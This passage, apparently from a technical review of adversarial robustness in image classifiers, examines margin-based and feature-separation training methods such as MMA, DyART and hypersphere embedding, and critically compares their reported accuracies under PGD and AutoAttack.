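Ordinary networks nevertheless have almost no robustness at the usual budget. The baseline cross-entropy networks for the two feature-separation losses had accuracies of 0.01% and 3.6% under PGD. Both papers predate the discovery of neural collapse, so neither measured how far its baseline had collapsed. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* also credits Papyan and colleagues with finding that robustness improves late in training. That improvement is compatible with these accuracies, since a network can become somewhat harder to attack and still fail on nearly every image at 8/255.

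The collapse occurs on training images and may not carry over to new ones. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 does not collapse on test images as it does on training images, and describes settings in which more collapse in training goes with worse test performance. A defender of feature separation could raise this point in reply, but it also weakens the case for the designed losses, which likewise act on training images. If tight clusters do not fully extend to unaltered test photographs, there is little reason to expect them to hold for photographs that an attacker has altered.

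*On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness* (2023) found that Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training produces strong collapse on both clean and perturbed images. TRADES, which penalises differences between a network's predictions on the clean and perturbed versions of an image, produced no collapse. TRADES networks are still robust, and the published one kept 53.08% accuracy under AutoAttack at a perturbation size of 0.031, more than the baseline network of Mądry and colleagues. Robustness therefore does not require collapse, and ordinarily trained networks can approach collapse without being robust.

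The 2023 paper also hints at where networks lose robustness. It discarded the last layer and labelled each image by its nearest neighbours in feature space, using features from different depths. Even in ordinary networks, early features could give surprisingly accurate and robust answers. Robustness then faded quickly from layer to layer in those networks, while adversarially trained networks kept it. This fits the sensitivity explanation, in which a small disturbance in the first layers grows as it passes through the network. It also suggests why a loss that arranges only the final features has so little effect on robustness.

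## Can training move the decision boundary further from the images?

A network trained with a loss that separates the classes in feature space can still change its answer a short distance from each training image. A more direct approach is to include the input margin, the distance from an image to the nearest point where the answer changes, in the training loss. Deep networks have no formula for this margin, so computing it requires a search for the shortest perturbation that changes the answer. Training also requires the gradient of that perturbation's length with respect to each weight.

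### Estimating the distance from one gradient

Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, replaced the search with a one-step estimate. For an image $x$ with true class $y$ and a rival class $j$, the distance to the boundary between the two classes is the size of the smallest $\delta$ that makes their logits equal. Elsayed and colleagues treated each logit as a straight line near the image:

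$$z_k(x+\delta) \approx z_k(x) + \nabla z_k(x) \cdot \delta$$

The logits are then equal when $(\nabla z_y - \nabla z_j) \cdot \delta = -(z_y - z_j)$. By Hölder's inequality, the left-hand side can be no larger than $\|\delta\|_p$ times $\|\nabla z_y - \nabla z_j\|_q$, where $1/p + 1/q = 1$, and a well-chosen $\delta$ reaches that limit. The estimated distance is therefore the logit gap divided by the size of the gradient difference. The large margin loss puts this ratio inside a hinge, a function that is zero once the distance reaches a target $\gamma$:

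$$L = \sum_{j \ne y} \max\left\{0,\; \gamma - \frac{z_y(x) - z_j(x)}{\|\nabla z_y(x) - \nabla z_j(x)\|_q}\right\}$$

Suppose that "cat" leads "dog" by 2, the gradient difference has size 40 and the target is 0.08. The estimated distance is 2/40 = 0.05, which is 0.03 short of the target, so "dog" adds 0.03 to the loss. If "dog" led by 2 instead, the ratio would be −0.05 and the loss 0.13, which is the 0.05 back to the boundary plus the target of 0.08 beyond it. Elsayed and colleagues also applied the loss to hidden layers by replacing $x$ with the layer's output. In their tests, networks trained with the loss at all layers did better than networks trained with it only at the input.

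The large margin loss estimates the distance to the decision boundary using only the slope at the image. It doesn't guarantee that distance, because a certificate needs the steepest slope anywhere within the radius. The estimate is exact for a linear classifier but can be badly wrong for a deep network. In the previous section's network with a sudden climb between grey values of 0.11 and 0.13, the slope at the dark image is zero, so the estimated distance is infinite, although the true input margin is 0.02. The estimate can also be too small. If a gap of 4 starts to shrink at a rate of 100 per unit, the formula gives 0.04, but the gap might level off at 2 and reach zero much further away.

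Training tends to produce overestimates of the distance to the boundary, because a network can reach the target distance by making its outputs nearly constant around each training image, without moving the boundary. Elsayed and colleagues found that their loss increased the average distance at the input from about 70 to about 100 on CIFAR-10, but they measured it with the same estimate that the network was trained to increase.

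Differentiating the loss exactly requires second derivatives of the network, so Elsayed and colleagues treated the denominator as a constant in each weight update and recalculated it at the next step. They found that this made little difference to accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. But with the denominator held constant, the update is aimed only at widening the logit gap, which a network can do by scaling up its logits without moving the decision boundary.

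The original results are mainly of historical interest, because Elsayed and colleagues tested with the fast gradient sign method and its iterative version. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.1, one of their networks was about 14 points more accurate than an ordinary network on images perturbed using another ordinary network. On ImageNet, their network had 44% accuracy under the one-step attack at the same budget, compared with 33% for an ordinary network. The ordinary network's 33% accuracy at so large a budget suggests that the attack was weak. Training took 20% to 60% longer than with cross-entropy, which is far less extra computation than adversarial training needs.

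In *Adversarial Margin Maximization Networks*, Yan, Guo and Zhang (2019) improved the estimate by repeating the linear step. They used DeepFool, an attack that moves the image to the estimated boundary, recalculates the gradient there and repeats until the predicted class changes. This takes one to three steps on CIFAR-10. They took the length of the whole perturbation as the estimated margin and differentiated through every step during training, including the gradients. They argue that holding the gradients constant would only enlarge a rescaled logit gap, an argument that applies equally to the shortcut of Elsayed and colleagues. However, Yan and colleagues mainly aimed to improve accuracy on clean test images.

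### Max-Margin Adversarial training

*MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) introduces Max-Margin Adversarial (MMA) training, which enlarges the input margin. The method finds the shortest perturbation that changes the network's answer, then trains the network to do better at that point. It does this without differentiating through the search for the perturbation.

1. Classify every image. If the network gets an image wrong, use the ordinary cross-entropy on the unaltered image, since there is no margin to enlarge yet.
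2. If the network gets the image right, run PGD with the budget stored for that image from the previous pass through the data.
3. Search along the line from the image through the perturbed image for the point where the answer changes. Look further out if PGD failed and closer in if it succeeded. Store the distance as the image's next budget.
4. If the distance is below a cap $d_{\max}$, compute the cross-entropy at the boundary point.
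5. Update the weights to lower these losses. For correctly classified images, the boundary term counts two thirds and the cross-entropy on the clean image one third.

Without the clean term in the last step, the loss became so flat around the images that PGD had trouble finding short perturbations.

To see why this moves the boundary outwards, suppose the gap between the true class and its strongest rival is $4 - 100r$ at distance $r$ from a grey-value image. The gap reaches zero at 0.04, which is the input margin. Now suppose one update raises the gap at this point from 0 to 0.5, which puts the point on the correct side of the boundary. If the update raises the whole line by the same amount, the gap becomes $4.5 - 100r$ and the margin grows to 0.045. Ding and colleagues proved that, in general, a small enough update of this kind increases the margin if the shortest perturbation is unique.

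The proof concerns the logit gap, but the algorithm uses cross-entropy because it gave more stable training. To connect the two, Ding and colleagues replaced the largest logit among the other classes with a smooth maximum over all of them, $\log \sum_{j \ne y} e^{z_j}$. The smooth maximum is never smaller than the largest of those logits, so the resulting boundary is never further from the image than the real one. At any point on this boundary, the true class has a probability of one half. The gradient of the cross-entropy there is half the gradient of the smoothed gap for every image, so training with either loss moves the weights in the same direction.

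### A separate budget for each image

Ordinary adversarial training lowers the loss at a fixed distance $\epsilon$, which can reduce the input margin. The same gap, $4 - 100r$, is −6 at a training distance of $\epsilon = 0.1$. An update that changes the gap to $3 - 80r$ raises it to −5 at that distance, so the training loss falls. But the image becomes easier to attack, because the gap now reaches zero at $r = 0.0375$ instead of 0.04.

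Ding and colleagues showed that adversarial training directly increases an image's margin, its distance from the decision boundary, only when the perturbation budget (the largest perturbation allowed in training) equals that margin. Training with a smaller budget raises a lower bound on the margin, while training with a larger one raises only an upper bound, which may not increase the margin itself. Max-margin adversarial (MMA) training avoids this mismatch by matching each image's budget to its current margin.

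Experiments by Ding and colleagues support this account. They estimated the l2 margins of 500 CIFAR-10 training images with a strong attack. After adversarial training with a fixed budget of 2.5, 37.8% of the margins were below 0.05, compared with 20.4% after MMA training with a cap of 3.0. Fixed-budget training at 24/255 in the l-infinity norm gave about 10% accuracy, the level of guessing. When they instead raised the budget gradually from zero, the network reached 58.4% clean accuracy and 41.1% accuracy under attack at 8/255.

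MMA was also less sensitive to its main setting, the cap on the margin. With caps of 12/255, 20/255 and 32/255, clean accuracy was 88.6%, 86.6% and 84.4%, and accuracy under attack at 8/255 was 43.4%, 46.9% and 47.2%. Training did not fail even with the 32/255 cap, although an l-infinity margin that large is unachievable for most images.

### How MMA performed in independent tests

The original tests of MMA overestimated its robustness, despite using 320 PGD attacks per image. Ten were generated on the network itself and the rest on 31 other networks, and an image counted as robust only if all of them failed. Ding and colleagues reported 47.18% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for the network with the largest cap. Croce and Hein measured 41.44% for the same network with AutoAttack.

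The difference seems to have arisen because hundreds of similar attacks missed adversarial examples that a different loss and choice of target could find. Auto-PGD left 50.12% accuracy with cross-entropy and 50.26% with the untargeted DLR loss, but only 41.74% with the targeted version. The gradient-free Square Attack left 55.53%, so the gradient was still useful and there was no sign of the severe masking seen in the feature-separation defences.

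The l2 result dropped much less under AutoAttack. At a budget of 0.5, Ding and colleagues reported 66.18% robust accuracy, compared with 66.09% under AutoAttack, and clean accuracy was 88.02%. MMA training therefore produces real robustness, unlike the losses that act only on clean features.

The MMA network's robust accuracy is 41.44%, below the 44.04% of the usual baseline from Mądry and colleagues. But the baseline network is larger, with 34 layers and a width factor of 10, compared with 28 layers and a width factor of 4 for the MMA network. These figures therefore don't show whether MMA training produces more robustness than ordinary adversarial training.

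*Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) removed this difference by using several methods to train the same design, a 28-layer network with a width factor of 10. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, accuracy was 44.02% with MMA and 53.20% with adversarial training. MMA also did worse at 16/255, with 13.78% compared with 16.12%, although Ding and colleagues had found that it did better at such large perturbations than adversarial training with a budget of 8/255. Xu and colleagues were promoting a competing method and may have tuned MMA less well than its designers would have. Even so, the nine-point gap at the standard budget is large, and there is little reason to prefer MMA there.

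### Tracking the boundary as it moves

The competing method is Dynamics-Aware Robust Training (DyART). Xu and colleagues began by asking how the boundary moves during training. Let $\phi$ be the logit margin, $\hat{x}$ the boundary point nearest to an image, and $\theta'$ the direction in which training is changing the weights. The input margin then grows at the speed

$$s = \frac{\nabla_\theta \phi(\hat{x}) \cdot \theta'}{\|\nabla_x \phi(\hat{x})\|_q}$$

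The numerator is the rate at which training raises the logit margin at the old boundary point, and the denominator is the steepness of the logit margin there. In the earlier example, an update raised the logit margin at the boundary by 0.5 and the steepness was 100, so the boundary moved outwards by 0.005.

Xu and colleagues calculated this speed for one step of adversarial training on two partly trained networks, one with no robustness and one with moderate robustness. Among correctly classified images with margins below 8/255, the boundary moved towards the image in 28.8% of cases for the first network and 29.4% for the second. Moving the boundary away from one vulnerable image often brought it closer to another. They measured only one batch per network, so the results don't show how much robustness is lost this way over a full training run.

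DyART uses the same formula to obtain the exact gradient of the input margin with respect to the weights. MMA points each image's update in the right direction but leaves out the division by the steepness, so it doesn't weight the images correctly against one another. The DyART formula also covers the l-infinity norm, which the margin gradient derived for MMA does not. To favour vulnerable images, DyART gives an image with margin $R$ a cost of

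$$h(R) = \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\, e^{-\alpha R} \;\text{ for } R < r_0, \qquad h(R) = 0 \;\text{ otherwise}$$

The pull on a margin is the slope of this curve, $e^{-\alpha R}$, which is largest for small margins. On CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 3 and the cutoff $r_0$ to 16/255. The pull then falls only from 1 at the boundary to 0.83 just below the cutoff, so it mildly favours the smallest margins. Training prioritises small margins mainly by ignoring images beyond the cutoff.

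Finding the nearest boundary point exactly would require a separate calculation for every rival class at every step. DyART instead uses a smooth maximum over the rivals' logits, as MMA does, but with a setting that keeps it closer to the true maximum. This smooth maximum defines a substitute boundary, where the logit margin is between 0 and 0.44 for ten classes. An adapted version of the FAB attack searches for the nearest point on this boundary in 20 steps. Training starts with ten ordinary passes through the data because only correctly classified images have a margin.

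In the one-step test on the network without robustness, DyART reduced the share of shrinking margins from 29.2% to 15.3% among images with margins below 4/255. The table gives Xu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results under AutoAttack, in percent, for networks of the same design.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.65 | 71.24 | 53.20 | 16.12 |
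| TRADES | 82.92 | 70.68 | 54.28 | 21.59 |
| MMA | 83.22 | 64.42 | 44.02 | 13.78 |
| DyART | 85.55 | 71.73 | 54.69 | 20.79 |

DyART has 1.5 points more robust accuracy than adversarial training at 8/255, with almost the same clean accuracy. It beats TRADES by only 0.4 points of robust accuracy, but by 2.6 points of clean accuracy. These gains are small compared with the effect of other training choices. Adversarial training with weight averaging and early stopping reaches 53.20% here, nine points above the older baseline, even though the network is slightly smaller. On Tiny-ImageNet, DyART's robust accuracy at 8/255 was 18.02%, compared with 16.46% for adversarial training and 17.79% for the best other method. With extra images from a generative model, DyART reached 63.89% robust accuracy and 93.69% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, which is about eleven points of robust accuracy below the best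 leaderboard entry.

### Which parts of DyART matter?

DyART differs from the large margin loss in several ways. In *Does simple trump complex?*, Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025) added DyART's components to the simpler loss to see which ones help. They used VGG-16, an older and smaller network design, on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. For each method, the table shows results, in percentages, for the network that did best against Auto-PGD with cross-entropy.

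| Training method | Clean accuracy | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 89.24 | 0 | 0 |
| Large margin loss | 87.35 | 14.29 | 0 |
| With ordinary training first | 86.44 | 27.64 | 0 |
| With ordinary training first and exponential cost, weight 25 | 85.15 | 26.78 | 0 |
| With ordinary training first and exponential cost, weight 1,000 | 83.60 | 49.26 | 0.13 |
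| With distances from FAB | 85.24 | 5.40 | 0 |
| With distances from FAB and smooth boundary | 85.26 | 25.70 | 0 |
| DyART | 72.81 | 33.52 | 33.24 |

Only DyART was robust. One of the simpler variants appeared much more robust than DyART under a cross-entropy attack but kept just 0.13% accuracy under AutoAttack. A plausible explanation is the shortcut in the large margin loss, which holds the denominator constant. A heavily weighted loss then keeps pushing the logits apart, which can saturate the cross-entropy and weaken the attack. Brooks and colleagues did not report the logits, so this remains a hypothesis.

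They conclude that starting with ordinary training, using the exponential cost and calculating the margin's gradient accurately all help, while calculating the distance more accurately does not. The evidence for the first two is weak because it comes only from the cross-entropy attack. The exponential cost did not help at a weight of 25, and they did not test the original hinge at a weight of 1,000. With DyART's settings on CIFAR-10, the two costs act on small margins with nearly equal strength, so the higher weight more likely caused the jump to 49.26%.

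The case for the gradient is stronger, since DyART is the only method in the comparison that uses it. But none of the tested variants removed only the accurate gradient from DyART, so a combination of its other components might also have contributed. Using the gradient also doesn't guarantee robustness. Another DyART network, which Brooks and colleagues selected for clean accuracy, had 84.89% clean accuracy but 0.01% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Their version of the large margin loss was simpler than the original, using only the highest-scoring rival and no loss at hidden layers, so we can't conclude from the zeros in the table that the full version fails.

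### Can a margin be too wide?

An image withstands an attack if its margin is larger than the attack's budget, and any extra margin adds nothing to robust accuracy at that budget. Suppose three images have margins of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.12. Their average margin is 0.05, but only the third image is robust at a budget of 0.031. If all three had margins of 0.035, the average would be lower, but all of them would be robust at that budget.

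It therefore matters whether training targets the smallest margin or the average. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness* (2019) found that ordinary training raises the smallest margin at the expense of the average, and argued that margin-based defences should be understood as raising the average. Yan and colleagues identified a weakness of averaging in their own earlier method. For a linear classifier with two equally large, separable classes, maximising the average margin places the boundary at right angles to the line between the class means. Images far from the boundary then influence its direction as much as the images close to it, which are the ones at risk.

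Excess margin can also reduce clean accuracy. Suppose a dark image has a grey value of 0.10 and an unusually dim light image has 0.30. A boundary at 0.20 classifies both correctly and gives each a margin of 0.10, about three times the budget of 8/255. Training that requires a margin of 0.25 for the dark image moves the boundary to 0.35 and misclassifies the light one.

Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli argued in 2021 that adversarial training causes a problem of this kind in deep networks. According to Xu and colleagues, their work improves robust training by limiting an unwarranted increase in the margin along adversarial directions. The method, helper-based adversarial training, adds helper examples labelled with a class other than the image's true one, which discourages the network from extending the true class further than necessary. *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin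 Adversarial Training* (2022) also argues that margins become excessive, and blames this for part of the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. Its method accounts for differences between training images and uses a second network as a teacher to obtain a more moderate boundary. Hameed and Buesser (2022), in *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting*, report that helper examples raise the clean accuracy of existing methods without lowering robust accuracy.

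The MMA results fit this concern. Raising the margin cap from 20/255 to 32/255 lowered clean accuracy by 2.2 points and improved accuracy under attack at 8/255 by only 0.3 points. But it improved accuracy under attack at 16/255 by 2.4 points, so whether a margin is too wide depends on the size of the perturbations the classifier is meant to resist.

### When the logit margin can stand in for the input margin

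The logit margin takes one run of the network and no search to compute, so it would be a convenient substitute for the input margin if both ranked images in the same order. Ngnawé and colleagues call a network margin-consistent if, for any two images, the one with the smaller input margin also has the smaller logit margin. They measure how close a network comes to this with the Kendall rank correlation, which is the share of image pairs that the two margins rank in the same order minus the share that they rank in opposite orders. Their highest correlation was 0.86, which means that the two margins agreed on about 93% of pairs.

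Distance to the boundary depends on the ratio of logit margin to slope, which may explain why the ranking was less reliable in the two networks trained to enlarge the input margin. If the logit margin falls at a similar rate around every image, a larger logit margin also means a greater distance. But an image with a logit margin of 4 and a slope of 40 is 0.1 from the boundary, while one with a logit margin of 2 and a slope of 10 is 0.2 away. Methods that adapt to each image's margin may allow the slope to vary more between images, though the correlations alone do not establish this.

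The logit margin also seems to be a poor guide to which images should get more weight in training. When Xu and colleagues combined TRADES with MAIL, which gives more weight to images with small logit margins, robust accuracy at 8/255 was 50.14%, compared with 54.28% for TRADES alone. GAIRAT, which measures an image's vulnerability by the number of attack steps needed to change its label, reached 38.16%, fifteen points below unweighted adversarial training.

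## Does class separation add anything to adversarial training?

Training on clean images alone with a loss that separates the classes gives almost no robustness, but several groups have added such losses to adversarial training, where the network also learns from perturbed images. Adversarial training already makes networks robust by itself, so a good score for the combination is little evidence that the added loss helps. The adversarially trained Max-Mahalanobis network kept 43.48% accuracy under AutoAttack, no more than the usual baseline. A fair test compares two networks with the same design, data and training schedule, one with the added loss and one without.

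### Why the combination could work

In the earlier grey-value example, two networks mapped a dark image with grey value 0.10 to a feature of exactly −10, so both had a centre loss of zero. One network's feature rose steadily with the grey value, while the other's jumped to 10 between 0.11 and 0.13. If an attacker raises the grey value by 8/255, to 0.131, the steady feature moves to −9.2 and its centre loss is 0.3, while the jumping feature moves to 10 and its loss is 200. The separation loss therefore penalises this sensitivity when it is computed on perturbed images, but not when it is computed on clean ones.

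Cross-entropy on the perturbed image also penalises the jump, because the jumping network now outputs "light". A separation term can help only if it has an effect that this cross-entropy loss lacks. Cross-entropy may have little further effect on a perturbed image once its features lie well inside the right region, while a separation term keeps drawing them towards the features of other images of the same class. This could leave a larger margin for perturbations not used in training.

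### Pulling perturbed images towards their own class

In *Metric Learning for Adversarial Robustness*, Mao, Zhong and colleagues (2019) examined where PGD moves an image's features. In an ordinary network, the features of perturbed truck images misclassified as "bird" landed in the middle of the bird cluster. After adversarial training, most still lay inside it. Mao and colleagues therefore added a triplet loss, which compares three images: a perturbed image $x'_a$, a clean image $x_p$ of the same class and a clean image $x_n$ of another class.

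$$L_{trip} = \max\big\{0,\; D(h(x'_a), h(x_p)) - D(h(x'_a), h(x_n)) + \alpha\big\}$$

The distance $D$ is one minus the absolute cosine of the angle between two feature vectors, and $\alpha$ is the desired margin. Suppose the features of a perturbed cat image are 0.30 from those of another cat and 0.20 from those of a dog, and $\alpha$ is 0.05. The loss is 0.15, and it reaches zero once the dog is at least 0.05 farther away than the other cat. Scaling up the features does not change the angles between them, so the network cannot lower this loss that way, as it could with the prototype conformity loss.

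Most images of other classes are already far enough away to give a loss of zero, so the network learns nothing from them. Mao and colleagues therefore used the nearest wrong-class image in a small batch, since searching the whole training set would take too long. With a randomly chosen wrong-class image, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 49.9% under a 20-step PGD attack from one random start, about four points above plain adversarial training. With 20 random starts, it dropped to 45.6%, compared with 45.2% for plain adversarial training and 50.0% for the version with the nearest image.

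Croce and Hein later tested the published network under AutoAttack at 8/255 and measured 47.41% accuracy, compared with 44.04% for the baseline of Mądry and colleagues, which has the same design. The baseline's clean accuracy of 87.14% matches the comparison network's in Mao and colleagues' tables, so the two are probably the same network. On this evidence, the triplet term added 3.4 points of robust accuracy, compared with 4.8 in the original tests, and lowered clean accuracy by 0.9 points. This compares only one network of each kind, and Mao and colleagues' tables show no spread across repeated runs.

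It is less clear that greater separation produced the gain. Mao and colleagues measured how far misclassified perturbed images lay from clean images of the class they were mistaken for, relative to the typical distance within that class. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the triplet loss raised this ratio only from 1.05 to 1.09. On Tiny-ImageNet it left the ratio at 0.99, yet accuracy under PGD rose by 1.2 points. *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Adversarial Training with Triplet Loss* (2019) describes a parallel method that also starts its triplets from perturbed images, on the grounds that these carry more information about the decision boundary than clean images.

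### Comparing directions instead of lengths

Ignoring the constant $b_k$, the logit for class $k$ is $w_k \cdot h = \|w_k\|\,\|h\|\cos\theta_k$, where $\theta_k$ is the angle between the class's weights and the image's features. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding*, set both lengths to 1, so that only the cosine remains. During training they also subtract a margin $m$ from the true class's cosine and multiply everything by a constant $s$:

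$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s(\cos\theta_y - m)}}{e^{s(\cos\theta_y - m)} + \sum_{k \ne y} e^{s\cos\theta_k}}$$

The CIFAR-10 experiments used $s = 15$ and $m = 0.2$. Suppose that for an image of a cat, the cosines are 0.6 for "cat", 0.5 for "dog" and 0 for the rest. The network predicts "cat", but the training loss is computed with logits of $15 \times (0.6 - 0.2) = 6$ for "cat" and $15 \times 0.5 = 7.5$ for "dog", as if the image were misclassified. The cat cosine has to exceed the dog cosine by more than 0.2 for "cat" to have the larger logit in the loss.

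Pang and colleagues argue that fixing the lengths also makes the training attack more efficient. With no constants $b_k$, changing the feature vector's length cannot change the predicted class, so an attack that alters the length wastes part of each step. In their test on an ordinary network, two PGD steps reduced accuracy to 50.4%, while two steps that ignored feature length reduced it to 33.8%. The normalisation adds about 1% to training time.

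Under standard 20-step PGD, hypersphere embedding raised the accuracy of a wide 34-layer network from 54.0% to 59.4% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.6 points. Much of this gain disappeared when Pang and colleagues attacked the training loss itself, including $s$ and $m$. Accuracy with the embedding fell to 55.3%, and to 52.5% when the attack ran for 500 steps.

The likely reason is that the standard attack worked with very flat probabilities. Pang and colleagues define the output as the softmax of the bare cosines, which lie between −1 and 1, so no class out of ten can get a probability above 0.45. In the example, "dog" would have only 1.6 times the weight of each other wrong class in the attack's gradient. With $s = 15$ it has about 1,800 times the weight, so the attack concentrates on the right target. The same effect could explain an odd pattern in their component tests. The logits are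 bounded only when both the feature and weight lengths are fixed, and normalising both gave 59.0%, compared with 54.5% for the features alone and 53.9% for the weights alone.

The lowest accuracy in any of their gradient-based tests is a better guide. With the embedding, it rose from 51.2% to 52.5% for plain adversarial training and hardly changed for TRADES (53.6% to 53.5%). It fell from 49.6% to 48.6% for adversarial logit pairing, which penalises differences between clean and perturbed logits.

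The 34-layer network with hypersphere embedding kept 53.16% accuracy under AutoAttack. Pang and colleagues don't list a matching network without the embedding, so the comparison has to come from other papers. *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2022) reports an average of 51.9% over three runs for the same design with plain adversarial training. Xu and colleagues reached 53.20% with a slightly smaller network, using weight averaging and no embedding. The embedding may therefore add about one percentage point or nothing.

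On ImageNet, Pang and colleagues report a larger gain, from 31.4% to 39.9% at 4/255 for a 50-layer network. That figure comes from standard PGD, so flat probabilities may have inflated it too. *Improving Adversarial Robustness with Hypersphere Embedding and Angular-based Regularizations* (2023) extends the method with two penalties based on the angles.

### Larger gains under weaker tests

Some of the largest claimed gains come from comparisons that cannot support them. *Towards Robust Fine-grained Recognition by Maximal Separation of Discriminative Features* (Nakka and Salzmann, 2020) uses photographs of 200 bird species, which often differ only in details such as the beak. Its loss pulls the features of the most informative image regions towards learned prototypes of the right species and away from the nearest prototype of any other. Adding this loss to adversarial training with one-step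 perturbations raised accuracy at 8/255 from 16.9% to 28.0% on one network design and from 19.4% to 23.1% on another. On a third design, the baseline failed to train. The test was a ten-step PGD attack, which had also greatly overstated the robustness of the prototype conformity loss.

In *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, Philippon and Gagné (2023) revisited the code-based ensembles that Tramèr and colleagues had broken. Members of the earlier ensembles shared layers, which made it easier to fool many of them at once. Philippon and Gagné used 16 fully separate networks, each predicting one bit of a 16-bit codeword. Without adversarial training, this ensemble kept 26.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation size of 0.031, while a version in which each group of four members shared a feature extractor kept 1.4%.

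They then trained each member on perturbations made to fool that member alone. Any two codewords differ in at least eight bits, so an attack on the whole ensemble may need to flip only four. Training on such attacks would give the other twelve members perturbations that have little effect on them. With two PGD steps per training image, training against individual members gave 41.6% accuracy under attack, compared with 34.2% for training against the whole ensemble. Clean accuracy was almost the same (80.7% and 80.5%). With five steps, accuracy under attack rose to 44.2%, but clean accuracy fell to 75.2%.

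These results support training the members separately, but they don't show that the codes help, because Philippon and Gagné did not train a single network or an ordinary ensemble on perturbed images for comparison. They also did not run AutoAttack or report repeated runs, and they tested each attack on 2,000 images. Accuracy depended heavily on the attack, falling from 41.1% under ordinary PGD to 26.4% when the attack kept any successful perturbation it found instead of only the last one. They used only untargeted attacks, although targeting each wrong class in turn had done the most damage to the older ensemble.

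### Removing the nearest wrong-class neighbour

Singh, Subramanyam and colleagues (2025), in *Nearest Neighbor Projection Removal Adversarial Training*, a method that reached journal publication in 2026, started from an observation about a handwritten-digit classifier trained on one-step perturbations. When they looked up an image's ten nearest neighbours from other classes, most came from a single class. The neighbours of a 5, for example, were mainly 8s. They proposed to remove whatever an image has in common with its nearest wrong-class neighbour before computing the loss:

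1. Perturb each image in a batch of 128 with PGD.
2. For each perturbed image, find the image in the batch with a different label whose output vector is closest in straight-line distance.
3. Subtract a fraction $\lambda$ of the projection that links the two vectors.
4. Do the same for the clean image.
5. Add the loss on the corrected perturbed image to $\beta$ times the loss on the corrected clean image, with $\beta$ between 4 and 6.

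Singh and colleagues describe these vectors as features but analyze them as logits. The correction requires labels, so the network runs without it after training.

The projection of a vector $z$ onto a neighbour $n$ is the part of $z$ that points along $n$. Take the cat image with logits 5 for "cat" and 3 for "dog", and a dog neighbour with 4 and 5, ignoring the other classes. The projection is (3.4, 4.3), and subtracting all of it leaves 1.6 for "cat" and −1.3 for "dog", so the logit margin grows from 2 to about 2.9. But the formula that Singh and colleagues print is different:

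$$\tilde z = z - \lambda\, \frac{z \cdot n}{\|z\|^2}\, z$$

This subtracts a multiple of $z$ itself, so it shrinks all the image's logits by the same factor and cannot turn the vector away from its neighbour. With their $\lambda = 0.001$, the logits in the example become 4.995 and 2.997. Even the ordinary projection would change each logit by less than 0.005 at this setting.

The theoretical claim depends on the same shrinkage. Singh and colleagues argue that the correction multiplies the last layer's weights by a factor below 1, which lowers the layer's Lipschitz constant and, in turn, the network's Rademacher complexity. Rademacher complexity measures how easily a family of functions can fit random labels, and a lower value gives a better guarantee for new images. However, the logit margin shrinks by the same factor as the Lipschitz constant, so the guaranteed radius, which depends on their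 ratio, does not change. The factor also differs from image to image, even though the weight matrix is the same for all of them. At $\lambda = 0.001$, the reduction for two nearly identical vectors is only about 0.1%.

Singh and colleagues added the correction to misclassification-aware adversarial training (MART), which gives extra weight to images that the network gets wrong without an attack. MART is therefore the right comparison. The table lists accuracies in percent at 8/255, first without and then with projection removal. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers. The C&W attack lowers the logit margin directly.

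| Images and network | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | C&W | AutoAttack | AutoAttack gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 80.70 → 81.26 | 54.02 → 54.82 | 49.35 → 50.07 | 47.49 → 49.14 | +1.65 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 55.03 → 55.43 | 30.32 → 31.55 | 26.60 → 28.19 | 25.13 → 26.31 | +1.18 |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 88.70 → 90.18 | 54.70 → 56.61 | 46.95 → 50.20 | 44.98 → 48.35 | +3.37 |
| CIFAR-10, wide 34-layer | 84.17 → 83.53 | – | – | 51.10 → 51.33 | +0.23 |
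| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 27.56 → 27.43 | 12.58 → 13.04 | – | – | – |
| Tiny-ImageNet, wide 34-layer | 46.94 → 42.71 | 26.82 → 26.53 | – | – | – |

Singh and colleagues took the baseline figures from earlier papers and report no repeated runs, which makes small differences hard to interpret. Kanai and colleagues measured 46.9% for MART on SVHN with a similar 18-layer network, almost two points above the baseline in the table. Using their figure as the baseline reduces the largest gain from 3.4 points to 1.5. The gain of 0.23 points on the wide network is smaller than the usual variation between training runs. TRADES, without any separation term, beats projection removal under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 with both networks and on SVHN. Projection removal has the best AutoAttack result in the comparison only on CIFAR-100. Its accuracy on that dataset rises from 31.55% under 20 PGD steps to 32.34%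 under 100, which is odd because a longer attack should do at least as much damage.

The results for different values of $\lambda$ give another reason for doubt. As $\lambda$ varied from 0.0001 to 0.1, accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 stayed between 54.14% and 54.82%. The correction almost vanishes at the lower end of that range, yet every setting scored above MART's 54.02%. Some other difference in training may therefore explain part of the gain. Singh and colleagues do find better-separated features under attack, with a silhouette score of 0.009 compared with −0.008. But this score runs from −1 to 1, and values near zero mean that the classes still overlap heavily.

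### Widening the smallest logit margins

Kanai and colleagues studied logits instead of features to find out why methods that give more weight to vulnerable images, such as GAIRAT and MAIL, do worse under AutoAttack than plain adversarial training. With plain adversarial training, the logit margins of perturbed training images formed two groups, one large and one near zero. The weighted methods lowered the margins of the easy images without raising those of the hard ones, which left a single group near zero.

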